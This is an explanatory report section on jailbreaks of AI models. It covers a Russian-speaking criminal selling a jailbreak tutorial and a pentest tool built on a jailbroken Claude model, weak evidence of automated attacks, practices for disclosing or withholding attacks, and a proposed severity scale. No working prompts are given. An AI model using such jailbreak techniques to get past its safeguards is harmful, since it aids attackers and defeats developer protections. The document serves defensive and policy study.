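In July 2026, researchers at the security company Cato Networks described a criminal who had turned jailbreaking into a business. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on March 31 the criminal, a Russian-speaking forum user, published a tutorial on getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus models. By June 21, the user was advertising a tool that used Opus 4.8 and another model to scan websites for weaknesses.

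The case shows that someone saw commercial value in jailbreaks of a current model and built a product around them in less than three months. The seller also claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4, and account bans do little to deter someone who can replace an account that cheaply.

This case is weaker evidence of harm. The claims about how well the jailbreaks and the tool worked come from the seller, who had an interest in exaggerating, and Mascellino reports no victims. Much of the tool consisted of conventional scanning programs, and the case doesn't show how much the jailbroken model added to what they could already do.

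Accounts from Mascellino and FAR.AI do not show that attackers outside research use the automated methods that work in experiments. Mascellino describes a person publishing methods on a forum, but does not report that a language model composed or reworded the prompts. FAR.AI states more generally that people have used models to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosive devices and develop exploits, but does not say how they got past any safeguards, or whether they had to.

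This absence is hard to interpret. A fluent prompt looks similar in a company's records whether a person or a model wrote it, so such attacks could be common without anyone recognising them. A rapid series of systematic variations would be better evidence of an automated attacker than the wording of any one prompt. Criminals may also have little need for automation while handwritten methods circulate on forums and weaker models remain available. FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one model can try another.

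Developers have the best evidence because they hold the conversations and account histories. Anthropic has promised to share its threat reports with the US government before publishing them, and to quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Such reports would have to record how attackers produced their prompts, as well as what they asked for, to measure how common model-written attacks are.

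### Publishing, delaying and withholding

Researchers who find an attack have to decide how much to publish. The argument for publishing everything is that others can then check the result and build defences. Huang and colleagues released JailMeter's code and data on these grounds. They acknowledge that someone could use their judge to improve jailbreaks, but argue that unreliable evaluation is the greater danger because it hides how vulnerable models are. This argument is easier to accept for a judge than for a collection of working prompts, which an attacker could use without further research.

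One compromise, used in software security, is for researchers to tell the developer first and publish after a delay. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far such practices can help with AI safeguards. Before publishing its February attack, UK AISI shared the results with Anthropic and OpenAI so that both could prepare. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the reporting service HackerOne.

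A delay is useful only if the developer can use the time to respond. A company that runs its own model can retrain a classifier in days or weeks. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies, so UK AISI considers jailbreaks of such models impossible to patch. Even a company that runs its own model may be unable to fix a weakness quickly, for example when a general method can produce new attacks after each fix.

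In that case researchers may withhold part of the work permanently. The institute published the idea behind its attack but withheld the attack prompts, the code and some details of the method. This seems to have kept the attack hard to reproduce, because a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to do so even with the institute's help. FAR.AI left some attacks out of its leaderboard, and the New York Times agreed not to name a system that the institute had gotten to explain how to make a lethal mixture.

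Research is harder to check when researchers withhold their material, as Bisconti and colleagues did with their poems and Maple and colleagues did with their attack methods. One remedy is to give the full material to a few trusted groups, who can confirm the result without publishing the prompts.

Public claims can also outrun the evidence. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Disputes like this are difficult to settle without an agreed definition. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on four questions:

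- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- On how many different tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

The answer to the first question can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find Log4Shell, but it would receive the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

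On the fourth question, ease of discovery, a technique that is already public gets the maximum score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its official severity, which gives researchers a reason to report it privately first. But the developer helps decide the severity rating and benefits from a low one, so outsiders need enough information to challenge the rating.
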